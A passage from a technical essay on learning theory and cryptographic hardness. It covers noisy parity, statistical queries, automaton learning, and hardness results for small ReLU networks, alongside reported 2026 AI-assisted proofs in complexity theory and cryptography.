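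One direction is easy to see. A short program containing a 128-bit key and the code for AES can print a million bits that look random, but fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. An efficient method for measuring the length of a string's shortest program would therefore distinguish the output of AES, or of any other candidate generator, from random strings. None of the results below provides such a method.

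About 25 years ago, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the **exponential time hypothesis**, that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found an algorithm that counts the solutions of 3-SAT formulas in subexponential time, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

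One-way functions can still exist given this result, since their definition only requires that inverting them take more than polynomial time. But the result limits how hard they can be to invert. Inverting a circuit with s gates can be written as a 3-SAT formula with about s variables, using a variable for each gate's value and a few clauses that force each gate to work correctly. If s is only a constant multiple of the input length, the new algorithm inverts the circuit in subexponential time, so no function with circuits that small can be exponentially hard to invert.

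For AES, this attack is much slower than brute force. The AES circuit has about s = 109,000 gates, so even an algorithm that took only 2^√s steps would need about 2^330, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

**VP ≠ VNP.** The determinant of a 2×2 matrix is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing determinants of any size, but Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there are none for permanents. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of the conjecture on 23 November. The proofs show that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many steps to compute the permanent.

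This result establishes hardness, so it can't weaken any candidate one-way function. It doesn't show that one exists either, because it concerns worst-case hardness for algebraic circuits and does not imply P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Even that proof would not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland, where B wins.

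**The new factoring bound.** Researchers express the time needed to factor a number N as

L_N[a, c] = e^(c·(ln N)^a·(ln ln N)^(1−a)),

ignoring smaller terms. When a is 1, the time is exponential in the number of digits, and when a is 0 it is polynomial. Lenstra and Pomerance proved a bound with a = 1/2 in 1992. On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that lowers a to 1/3, as described in Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026).

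This affects only one candidate, the multiplication of large primes, and barely changes its security in practice. The number field sieve, an existing factoring method, already seems to run with a = 1/3, although its analysis relies on unproved assumptions. The constant c is over 100 in Google's bound and 1 in the older one. By the formula, Google's bound is better only for numbers with trillions of digits, while a standard RSA key has 617.

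**Lattice schemes.** Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a secret vector from inner products that contain small errors. Some hardness results for neural networks also rest on it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers, use structured versions of LWE, whose algebraic pattern keeps the keys short. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm that, for large enough keys, is much faster than earlier attacks on some of these structured problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* describes its running time as quasi-polynomial, only slightly above polynomial, when the problems are scaled up in a certain way.

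The algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the sizes in use. Cryptographers who reviewed it estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the two standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The attack therefore weakens the case for one family of candidates, and only against an opponent with a quantum computer, which B does not have in this game.

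In a comment on 24 November, Aaronson said he had heard a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to factor in polynomial time on ordinary computers, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術* (2026). The next day he wrote that he was virtually certain the labs had one or more "bombs", but much less sure what they were. Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026) reported on 3 December that there was still no concrete proof.

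If the rumour is true, multiplying large primes is not a one-way function, even if the algorithm is far too slow to break a real key. But AES and SHA-256 do not depend on factoring. Factoring, elliptic curves and lattices matter mainly for public-key cryptography. Even if every public-key scheme failed, we might still live in Minicrypt, where A can defeat B with a secret key and a good cipher.

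## Random inputs, chosen inputs and averages

What B can learn depends on both the circuit and the form of the data. In the standard example, the hidden parity problem, altering only the form of the data can change B's task from easy to infeasible.

A picks a random subset S of the n input positions, and C(x) is the XOR of the bits of x at those positions. In other words, C(x) is 1 when an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Write S as a string s of n bits, where s_i is 1 if position i belongs to S. Then

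C(x) = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_n·x_n (mod 2).

There are 2^n possible subsets. At four gates per XOR, a circuit for any subset of 100 positions needs fewer than 400 gates.

### Clean random samples

Each sample gives B a linear equation in the unknown bits of s. Take n = 4, and suppose B receives these four samples:

| x | C(x) | Equation (mod 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
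| 1111 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | s₂ + s₄ = 1 |

B can use Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to cancel unknowns. Modulo 2, any unknown that appears in two equations drops out of their sum. Adding the equations for 1101 and 0101 leaves s₁ = 1, and adding those for 1101 and 1111 leaves s₃ = 1. The equation for 0110 then gives s₂ = 0, and the one for 0101 gives s₄ = 1. So S consists of positions 1, 3 and 4.

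For n = 100, elimination takes about a million (n³) bit operations. B also needs enough samples to rule out every wrong string. With 120 samples, the chance that any wrong string fits them all is less than one in a million, by the same counting argument as for wrong AES keys.

### Noisy random samples

Now suppose that noise flips each label independently with probability 10%. A few hundred samples still determine s, since the right string fits about 90% of them and a wrong one fits about half. But elimination fails, because adding equations also adds up their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of t labels is right with probability

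½ + ½(1 − 2η)^t.

When noise flips 10% of the labels, the sum of two labels is right 82% of the time. With 100 unknowns, elimination typically sums about 50 samples together to isolate one unknown, and the result is right only 50.0007% of the time.

Blum and colleagues' algorithm collects far more samples than B needs to determine s, so that it can add fewer of them together. For n = 100, B could divide the positions into five blocks of 20 and collect about five million samples. B groups the samples by the contents of their last block, which has about a million possible values. Within each group, B adds one sample to all the others, which makes the last block zero in every sum. Three more rounds clear three more blocks. Each remaining sum combines 16 samples and has only 20 positions that can be nonzero, so there is a good chance that at least one sum has a single 1, in position 1. The label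 of such a sum equals s₁ 51.4% of the time. B repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

With the best choice of blocks, the algorithm needs 2^(O(n/log n)) samples and about as much time, while trying every subset takes 2^n steps. In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of samples to slightly more than n, but with a longer running time. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, report that these two results remain the best known after more than 20 years. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method, and cryptographers have built encryption and authentication schemes on the assumption that none exists. LWE is the same kind of problem with a modulus larger than 2.

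At n = 100 and 10% noise, though, B can succeed with a much cruder method. B picks 100 linearly independent samples, solves for s as if all their labels were correct, and checks the answer against other samples. All 100 labels are correct in about one attempt in 38,000, so a laptop can make enough attempts to find s. At n = 1,000, the chance falls to about one in 10^46.

### Noisy labels on chosen inputs

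If B can choose the inputs, the noisy problem becomes easy. To find s_i, B picks a random x, asks for its label, flips bit i of x and asks again. The other positions contribute equally to both labels, so without noise the labels differ exactly when i belongs to S. With 10% noise, the comparison is correct if both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

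B repeats this for 50 random values of x and takes a majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−2·50·0.32²), or about one in 28,000. The chance of a mistake at one or more of the 100 positions is therefore at most 0.4%, so B recovers the whole subset with probability above 99%, using 10,000 queries (50 pairs of queries per position).

Comparing pairs at fresh random inputs works whether the noise is fixed for each input or redrawn for each query. B could instead ask repeatedly about the input whose only 1 is in position i, since its true label is s_i, but repetition doesn't help if the noise is fixed, because B gets the same answer every time.

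The vote requires the noise to be independent of the inputs. An opponent who could choose which 25% of labels to corrupt could spoil half the pairs for one position, making the vote useless there. Even then, B could find every subset whose parity correlates substantially with the labels, using a method that Servedio describes and that Kushilevitz and Mansour based on work by Goldreich and Levin. B builds up candidate subsets one position at a time, uses chosen inputs to estimate the total squared correlation of all subsets that share a given beginning, and drops the beginnings with low totals.

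### Averages

Some learners use only averages over the distribution of samples. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced, B submits a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. For example, B might ask how often the label equals bit 7 of the input. B can estimate such an average from about 1/τ² random samples, so anything B can learn from averages it can also learn from random samples.

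Averages have the advantage of tolerating random label noise. If each label is flipped with probability η, every correlation with the label shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, and B can correct for that. Kearns showed that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from samples with random label noise.

But averages are almost useless for finding a hidden parity. The proof uses the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. Write the labels as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, and let χ_S(x) be the label that subset S gives input x. If S and T differ, some position belongs to only one of them. Flipping the bit there changes the sign of exactly one of χ_S(x) and χ_T(x), so it changes the sign of their product. Each input can therefore be paired with its flipped version so that their products cancel, and the average of χ_S·χ_T over all inputs is zero.

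Now compare the true answer to a query φ with the answer B would get if the labels were coin flips. The difference is the average of χ_S(x)·ψ(x), where

ψ(x) = (φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)) / 2.

This is the correlation between ψ and the parity for S. Parities for different subsets are uncorrelated, so by Bessel's inequality the squares of their correlations with ψ add up to at most the average of ψ², which is at most 1. The difference can therefore exceed τ for at most 1/τ² subsets. For every other subset, the coin-flip answer is within the tolerance and contains no information about S.

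With τ = 0.001, each query therefore rules out at most a million of the 2^100 subsets, so more than 90% would remain after 10^23 queries. By the same inequality, any fixed predictor reaches 51% accuracy on at most 2,500 of the 2^100 parities, so B cannot achieve even weak prediction.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives this argument for functions that copy a single input bit, but the argument works for any family of uncorrelated functions. It needs no assumption about one-way functions, and it holds even if B has unlimited computing time.

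The argument also requires the inputs to be uniformly random, or close to it. If each of 100 bits were 1 with probability 1/200, then 61% of the inputs with bit i set would have no other bit set, and the average label on those inputs would reveal whether i belongs to S. The family must also be large. If B knows that S has three positions, there are only 161,700 candidates, and B can test each with one query. Finally, the argument allows the errors in the answers to take whatever values hide S best, but real sampling errors may not take those values.

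### Gradient descent on parities

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. Each component of that direction, the gradient, is an average over the data of some function of x and y. If the gradient is known only up to an error τ, then for nearly every S it could be the same as the gradient for random labels. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* notes that standard networks of linear size can compute any parity, so the network itself is not the obstacle.

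In *The subset parity learning problem*, Vaintrob concludes that gradient descent fails to learn a hidden parity with any polynomial-size architecture and any batch size (the number of examples averaged at each step). Vaintrob compares the problem to hunting for treasure with a box that says "warmer" or "colder" but almost always answers at random.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that what stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradient. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD with a fresh batch at each step can imitate any efficient algorithm that works from samples, including Gaussian elimination. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², it can do no more than statistical queries can. With a rounding error of about 0.001, SGD can imitate these algorithms using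 batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the limit to statistical queries applies only once batches reach several million.

The imitation is easiest to picture when each batch contains a single example. The gradient then depends only on that example, so a specially designed network can copy the example into its weights. Once the network has stored enough examples, another part of it carries out the elimination.

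Barzilai and Shamir call such networks highly synthetic and point to strong experimental evidence that standard networks fail on parities. They also give a case where the theory of statistical queries overestimates the difficulty of learning. The theory predicts that finding which of d input bits a function copies takes computation polynomial in d, but SGD on a simple network needs only about log d steps.

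In their main results, they prove without using statistical queries that ordinary SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions, a continuous analogue of parities, in polynomially many steps. The signal in each gradient is so small compared with the noise that the weights move almost randomly and stay nearly unaligned with the relevant direction. This is better evidence about ordinary training than the query bound, though it concerns a different family of functions.

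When the subset is small, gradient descent can gradually strengthen the network's response to the relevant bits, even though the network's accuracy barely changes for a long time. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes this result, which is due to Barak and colleagues. The amount of training needed still rises quickly with the subset's size k. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) proved in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that one form of SGD with b-bit gradients needs at least about √N/2^b fresh examples, where N is the number of subsets of size k.

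Singhal and colleagues also searched for a program directly. They gave labelled examples to a pretrained language model, which proposed programs, and then ran the programs and scored them on held-out examples. From 200 examples, this method often recovered the exact rule for variants of parity and other algorithmic tasks. Transformers trained by SGD often fitted the same data without generalising.

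Richer samples can help too. If each sample also listed the running XOR after every position, B could read S off a few samples, because that value changes at position i only if x_i is 1 and i belongs to S. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies samples that include intermediate steps of this general kind and finds that they are enough to learn noisy parities.

### Where choosing inputs helps

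Finite automata are the classic case. A finite automaton reads its input one bit at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The state in which it stops determines the output. An automaton with about 2n states can compute a hidden parity by tracking its position and the running XOR. Small automata can therefore compute every parity, and averages are not enough to learn them in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, random samples are not enough either.

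In 1987 Dana Angluin gave an efficient method that uses chosen inputs and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, B proposes a complete automaton and either learns that it is correct or receives an input on which it is wrong.

Suppose the hidden automaton outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is divisible by three. B starts with short inputs and finds that the empty string gives 1, while the strings 1 and 11 both give 0. B therefore proposes a two-state automaton in which 1 and 11 lead to the same state. B then receives the counterexample 111, for which the correct output is 1 but B's automaton gives 0. The strings 1 and 11 must lead to different states, because adding another 1 to each gives different outputs. B adds a third state, and the new automaton is correct.

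In general, B uses each counterexample, and some further queries, to find at least one new state. B therefore needs at most m proposals to learn an automaton with m states, and the total time is polynomial in m and the length of the longest counterexample.

The game has no one to answer equivalence queries, but B can use random samples instead. B tests each proposed automaton on ln(1/δ)/ε samples, and any sample the automaton gets wrong serves as a counterexample. An automaton with accuracy below 1 − ε passes a test with probability at most δ. For a 1,000-state automaton and 99% accuracy, about 1,150 samples per test keep the total risk of accepting a less accurate automaton below 1%.

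Choosing inputs also helps when C depends on only k of its n bits. B finds two inputs with different outputs and then repeatedly halves the set of bits on which they differ, always keeping a pair whose outputs differ. If the first two inputs differ on 100 bits, seven more queries are enough to find one relevant bit. Servedio gives the total time as polynomial in n and 2^k, whereas the fastest known method for uniformly random samples takes about n^(0.6k) steps.

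A third example is the DNF formula, an OR of ANDs. Jeffrey Jackson showed in 1997 that B can efficiently learn polynomial-size DNF formulas under uniformly random inputs if B may also choose inputs. From random samples alone, the best known method takes n^(O(log n)) steps. Learning from averages alone provably takes more than polynomial effort, because a DNF formula with n terms can compute the parity of about log₂ n bits.

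### Where choosing inputs does not help

Pseudorandom functions are by definition unpredictable even to a learner that chooses the inputs. Jackson's method for learning DNF formulas needs uniformly random inputs, but B may have to predict C under some other distribution. Angluin and Kharitonov showed in 1995 that if DNF formulas aren't efficiently learnable from random samples under arbitrary distributions, choosing inputs doesn't make them so. Their result assumes that there are one-way functions that even polynomial-size circuits cannot invert.

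The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a learner L can learn DNF formulas using chosen inputs. B has only random samples, but can still use L as follows.

1. B creates a signing key, signs every random input and gives L the signed inputs with their labels.
2. B treats the hidden function as one that equals C on correctly signed inputs and 1 on all others.
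3. When L asks about an input of its own, B answers 1 unless the input is one that B has already signed, in which case B knows the label.

L cannot forge signatures, so B's answers are almost certainly right. L therefore learns to predict C on signed inputs without B choosing any input for C. The new function is still a DNF formula, because each input also includes a record of the signature check. An invalid record has an error in at least one small step, and an OR of small conditions can detect that error.

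Regular expressions are text patterns that programmers use to search and check data. They describe exactly the same sets of strings as finite automata, so Angluin's method can learn these sets. But its running time depends on the size of the automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the regular expression.

Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, proved that short regular expressions are hard to learn over arbitrary distributions even with chosen inputs. They translate each AND in a DNF formula into a pattern with one symbol per position. With four inputs, "x₁ is 1, x₃ is 0 and x₄ is 1" becomes

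1(0|1)01,

where (0|1) matches either bit. A regular expression can list such patterns as alternatives, so a learner for regular expressions would also learn DNF formulas. Hardness then follows from Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem, together with any one of several assumptions that make DNF formulas hard to learn from random samples. One of these is a version of noisy parity in which each equation involves only a few unknowns.

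Nobody knows whether ordinary regular expressions become easy to learn over uniformly random inputs when the learner can also choose inputs. Attias and colleagues show that learning is hard even then if the expressions may also use intersection or complement, assuming that RSA is secure or that certain related number-theoretic problems are hard.

### Weak pseudorandom functions

A weak pseudorandom function is a keyed family f_k that looks random to any efficient observer who sees its outputs only on random inputs. Every pseudorandom function is also a weak one. If B gets only random samples, a weak pseudorandom function is enough for A, because the distinguisher built from a learner then also uses only random inputs.

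A weak pseudorandom function that fails against chosen inputs is easy to build. One can start with a pseudorandom function that has a 128-bit key and 128-bit inputs, and replace its outputs on the inputs 1 to 128 with the bits of the key. The chance that 1.7 million random samples include any of these inputs is less than one in 10^30, but someone who chooses inputs can read the whole key with 128 queries.

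Learning with rounding (LWR) is a more natural candidate. Its key is a secret vector s of whole numbers modulo q. For an input vector x, the function computes the inner product of x and s modulo q and outputs only its leading bits. The rounding replaces the random noise in LWE, so the same input always gives the same output. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable choices of q and the length of s, the outputs on random inputs look random.

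Someone who can choose the inputs can recover this function too. Suppose q is 1,024 and the output is the top bit of the inner product. If the input has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the output is the top bit of s_i. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 gives the remaining bits in order, so ten queries reveal s_i.

In the table below, "hard" means that no efficient learner exists under standard cryptographic or average-case assumptions. The entries about exponential and superpolynomial effort hold without any assumption. B may use random samples as well as chosen inputs.

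| Hidden function | Random samples | Averages only | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of some inputs | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Parity, uniform inputs, clean labels | Easy | Exponential effort | Easy |
| Parity, uniform inputs, noisy labels | No polynomial-time method known | Exponential effort | Easy |
| Small finite automata | Hard | Exponential effort | Easy |
| DNF formulas, uniform inputs | n^(O(log n)) steps with the best known method | Superpolynomial effort | Easy |
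| DNF formulas, arbitrary distributions | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Short regular expressions, arbitrary distributions | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Weak pseudorandom functions | Hard | Hard | Easy for some families |
| Pseudorandom functions | Hard | Hard | Hard |

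## The view that the hardness reaches neural networks

No efficient learner can learn a pseudorandom function, even if it can choose the inputs. One view is that this hardness applies directly to neural networks, because a network can compute anything that a circuit of similar size can.

The most common unit in modern networks is the ReLU. It takes a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For two bits a and b,

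a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1),

a XOR b = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

and NOT a is 1 − a. One ReLU can therefore replace each AND or XOR gate. The AES circuit becomes a network of about 32,000 ReLUs, plus some units that carry values forward to later layers. If AES behaves like a pseudorandom function, no feasible method can predict that network's output bit from samples.

This argument is weak on its own because the network is a cipher in a different notation, has a great many layers, and takes strings of bits as input. The stronger case comes from much simpler networks that are still hard to learn.

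### How simple a hard network can be

A constant-depth threshold circuit has a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, though the layers may get wider as n grows. It is a shallow neural network with a step function in place of the ReLU. Naor and Reingold showed that such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, as Qian (2026) recounts in *Information Loss Is All You Need*. Their constructions rely on either the hardness of factoring or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns powers of a number in modular arithmetic. Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen added lattice-based constructions in 2012. So even a network with a constant number of layers can compute a function that B cannot predict by querying it on chosen inputs.

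B can learn a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate, from uniformly random samples in quasi-polynomial time, using a method that Linial, Mansour and Nisan published in 1993. Correlations with parities of few bits determine nearly all of such a circuit's behaviour, and B can estimate them one by one. A constant-depth pseudorandom function that must withstand quasi-polynomial attacks therefore needs stronger gates, such as threshold gates.

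Quasi-polynomial time can still be very long, since n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 at n = 1,000. AND/OR circuits that can be learned in quasi-polynomial time may therefore still be too hard for any polynomial-time learner. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) shows that, under its assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on all polynomial-size AND/OR circuits with three layers of gates when the inputs are uniformly random.

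A single threshold gate is easy to learn from correct labels. It divides the input space into two halfspaces, so the AND of several gates is an intersection of halfspaces. This AND is a threshold network with two layers. In 2006 Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of n^ε halfspaces are hard to learn for any fixed ε > 0, assuming that the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points generated by a set of vectors) is hard to find even approximately. Daniely and Vardi later showed hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows with n, however slowly. In both results, an opponent may choose the distribution of inputs, so they don't show that these intersections are hard to learn from uniformly random inputs.

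### Local pseudorandom generators

Daniely and Vardi's assumption concerns a generator that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000. Its seed is a secret string of n bits. For each output bit, the generator picks k positions in the seed at random, publishes them, and applies a fixed rule P to the seed bits at those positions. One candidate for P takes the majority of some of the bits and XORs it with all the others. The generator is called local because k stays constant while the output grows to n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. They assume that, for every such power, some P makes the output hard to distinguish from coin flips.

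The generator becomes a hidden circuit C if the input x specifies k positions in the seed and C(x) is P applied to the seed bits there. Daniely and Vardi encode each position as a block of n bits, with a 0 at that position and 1s elsewhere. Suppose that n is 4 and the seed is 0110. The seed has 0s at positions 1 and 4, so the AND of bits 1 and 4 of a block is 1 exactly when the seed bit at the encoded position is 1. The AND is 1 for the block 1011, which encodes position 2, and 0 for the block 0111, which encodes position 1. C is then an OR of at most 2^k ANDs, with one AND for each pattern of seed bits on which P outputs 1.

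A network with one layer of ReLUs can compute the same function, so networks can be hard to learn even with very few units. Under a stronger assumption about the majority-and-XOR rule, Daniely and Vardi show that learning networks with k ReLUs takes at least about n^(βk) steps for some constant β. If a published conjecture about this rule is true, β can be 1/21, and learning networks with 210 ReLUs would take at least about n^10 steps, or 10^30 at n = 1,000. Here, too, an opponent picks the distribution of inputs.

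### Lifting a Boolean problem to Gaussian inputs

Networks usually take real numbers as inputs. In theory, the standard test case is the standard Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Hardness on bits does not automatically carry over to Gaussian inputs, but Daniely and Vardi devised a construction, known as a lift, that transfers it. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) explains and improves the lift.

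Suppose a small ReLU network computes a function f that takes values between 0 and 1 and is hard to predict on random bits. If some algorithm L can learn slightly deeper networks from Gaussian inputs, then B, who has only samples (x, f(x)), can use L to predict f.

B first turns each x into a Gaussian input z. For each bit, B draws a number from the bell curve and makes it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if the bit is 0. The bits are fair coin flips, so z is exactly Gaussian, and the signs of its entries encode x.

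L's guarantee would not apply if B now gave L the pair (z, f(x)). That label can jump when a coordinate of z crosses zero, but a ReLU network's output is continuous, so no ReLU network would fit the labels exactly.

Daniely and Vardi solve this with two simple functions, each of which takes only a few ReLUs. The ramp r(t) is 0 up to −δ, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from δ onwards. The bump u(t) is 1 between −δ and δ and falls to 0 at −2δ and 2δ. The lifted network is

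F(z) = ReLU(f(r(z₁), …, r(z_n)) − u(z₁) − … − u(z_n)).

If no coordinate of z is within δ of zero, the ramps return the bits of x exactly. If some coordinate is that close, its ramp may return a fraction, on which f's output may be meaningless. But the bump for that coordinate is then 1, which is at least as large as f's output, so F(z) is 0 regardless. In both cases

F(z) = ReLU(f(x) − u(z₁) − … − u(z_n)).

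B can compute this from z and the label f(x) alone. L therefore receives Gaussian inputs with labels that a ReLU network fits exactly.

For example, let f be the XOR of two bits, x = 10 and δ = 0.0001. If B draws the sizes 0.8 and 1.3, then z is (0.8, −1.3) and the label stays at 1. If the second size is 0.00015 instead, its bump is 0.5 and the label becomes 0.5. If the second size is 0.00005, the label becomes 0. Such small draws are rare enough that, with 100 coordinates, about 98.4% of samples keep their original labels. But the network needs steep slopes, up to 10,000 in this example.

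Suppose L returns a predictor h whose average squared error on F is at most 1/64. To predict f on a fresh x, B builds a z in the same way and rounds h(z) to 0 or 1. If δ is small enough, h(z) predicts f(x) with an average squared error of at most 1/16. Rounding gives the wrong bit only if h(z) is off by at least 1/2, a squared error of at least 1/4, so B is wrong at most a quarter of the time. L therefore cannot exist if nobody can predict f.

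The lift adds two layers of ReLUs, one for the ramps and bumps and one for the outer ReLU. Starting from local pseudorandom generators, Daniely and Vardi obtain hard-to-learn networks with three layers of ReLUs, counting the one at the output. Chen and colleagues use one fewer layer when f depends on its input only through a whole number with few possible values. Parities meet this condition because they depend only on the number of selected 1s, and so do the functions in learning with rounding (LWR), which round an inner product. Assuming that no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm solves LWR, Chen and colleagues show that networks with two layers of ReLUs are hard to learn from exact labels on Gaussian inputs.

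Starting from parities, Chen and colleagues also prove, without any assumption, that learners limited to averages cannot efficiently learn two-layer networks. Vempala and Wilmes had cast doubt on such a result by showing that a method using only averages can efficiently learn any family of real-valued functions in which two different members almost never agree. Their method does not apply to the lifted networks, because any two of these give identical outputs on a substantial share of inputs.

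The lift also works for chosen inputs. When L queries a point z, B queries f at the signs of z and adjusts the answer. If either the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption or the hardness of learning with errors (LWE) holds, the lift turns pseudorandom functions with shallow circuits into constant-depth ReLU networks that B cannot learn even with chosen inputs. These networks must have more than one layer of ReLUs, because networks with a single layer can be learned from chosen inputs.

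### One layer of ReLUs

For a single layer, the hardness results on Gaussian inputs need some noise in the labels. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied functions of the form

f(x) = cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩),

where w is a hidden direction in d dimensions, ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product and γ is at least 2√d. In 100 dimensions, the cosine goes through at least 20 full cycles when the inner product changes by 1. One layer of ReLUs can approximate such a function closely.

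The hardness comes from a continuous version of LWE, in which B sees only the fractional part of γ⟨w, x⟩ with a little noise added. The cosine depends only on that fractional part, so these samples convert directly into labelled examples of the cosine function. Song and colleagues let an opponent shift each label by up to a small amount, which must be at least one over a polynomial in d. Any efficient algorithm that predicts the shifted labels slightly better than a constant guess would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating shortest vectors in every lattice.

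Without the noise, the problem becomes easy. If the errors are smaller than roughly e^(−d³), a 1982 method for finding short lattice vectors recovers w from only d + 1 samples. Like Gaussian elimination on parities, it uses exact individual samples and succeeds where methods based on averages do not, but even slight noise makes it fail.

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, replaced the opponent's errors with Gaussian noise and the approximation with an exact network. Their hardness result requires somewhat more than √d ReLUs, and it holds for noise as small as one over any polynomial. Some delicate algorithm might still work when the noise is exponentially small or absent. They doubt such an algorithm would be of much practical use, since real data always contain some noise.

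Restricting the weights can make a single layer easy to learn. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks that have no biases and combine their ReLUs using only positive weights. Chen and colleagues had listed a problem of this kind as open. A single threshold gate, however, becomes hard to learn if the labels may be arbitrary and B only has to do about as well as the best gate. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves a version of this from LWE.

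### Firmer assumptions and structured data

The LWR assumption behind the two-layer result is a weak point because known proofs that LWR is as hard as LWE need a modulus that grows with the number of samples. If the modulus is a billion, the proofs cover at most about a billion samples. But a learner may use any polynomial number of samples, so no fixed polynomial modulus is large enough for the proofs to cover every learner.

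Qian avoids this problem by rounding differently. The hidden function multiplies a random matrix by a secret vector modulo a prime q. It then takes fixed sums and differences of the results, divides them by q, rounds them down and adds them up modulo q. One choice of parameters works for every polynomial number of samples. Two layers of ReLUs can compute the function, its inputs are uniform on a finite grid, and its labels contain no noise. Slightly more samples than the secret vector has entries are enough to determine the vector, but an efficient method for finding it would give a quantum algorithm for worst-case problems on general lattices. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the structured lattices in which Anthropic recently lost some confidence.

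Real data are neither Gaussian nor uniform. Many researchers believe that images and similar data lie near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A photograph has millions of pixel values, but a face can vary in far fewer ways. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, show that this assumption alone does not make learning easy. Even a one-dimensional curve that never bends sharply can wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, and the Boolean hardness results then apply along it. If polynomially many samples cover the manifold closely, B can predict a network of constant depth by copying the label of the nearest sample. Kiani and colleagues think that real data probably fall between these two cases.

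| Result | Layers of ReLUs | Inputs | Labels | Main assumption | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | Gaussian | Exact | Local pseudorandom generators | Random samples |
| Song and colleagues | 1 (approximately) | Gaussian | Small errors set by an opponent | Worst-case lattice problems | Random samples |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | Exact | LWR | Random samples |
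| Chen and colleagues | A larger constant | Gaussian | Exact | Diffie–Hellman or LWE | Chosen inputs |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Gaussian | Small Gaussian noise | Worst-case lattice problems | Random samples |
| Kiani and colleagues | 1 | On a manifold of bounded curvature | Exact | None for averages, cryptographic for all learners | Averages or random samples |
| Qian | 2 | Uniform on a finite grid | Exact | Worst-case lattice problems | Random samples |

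### What follows for training and reverse-engineering

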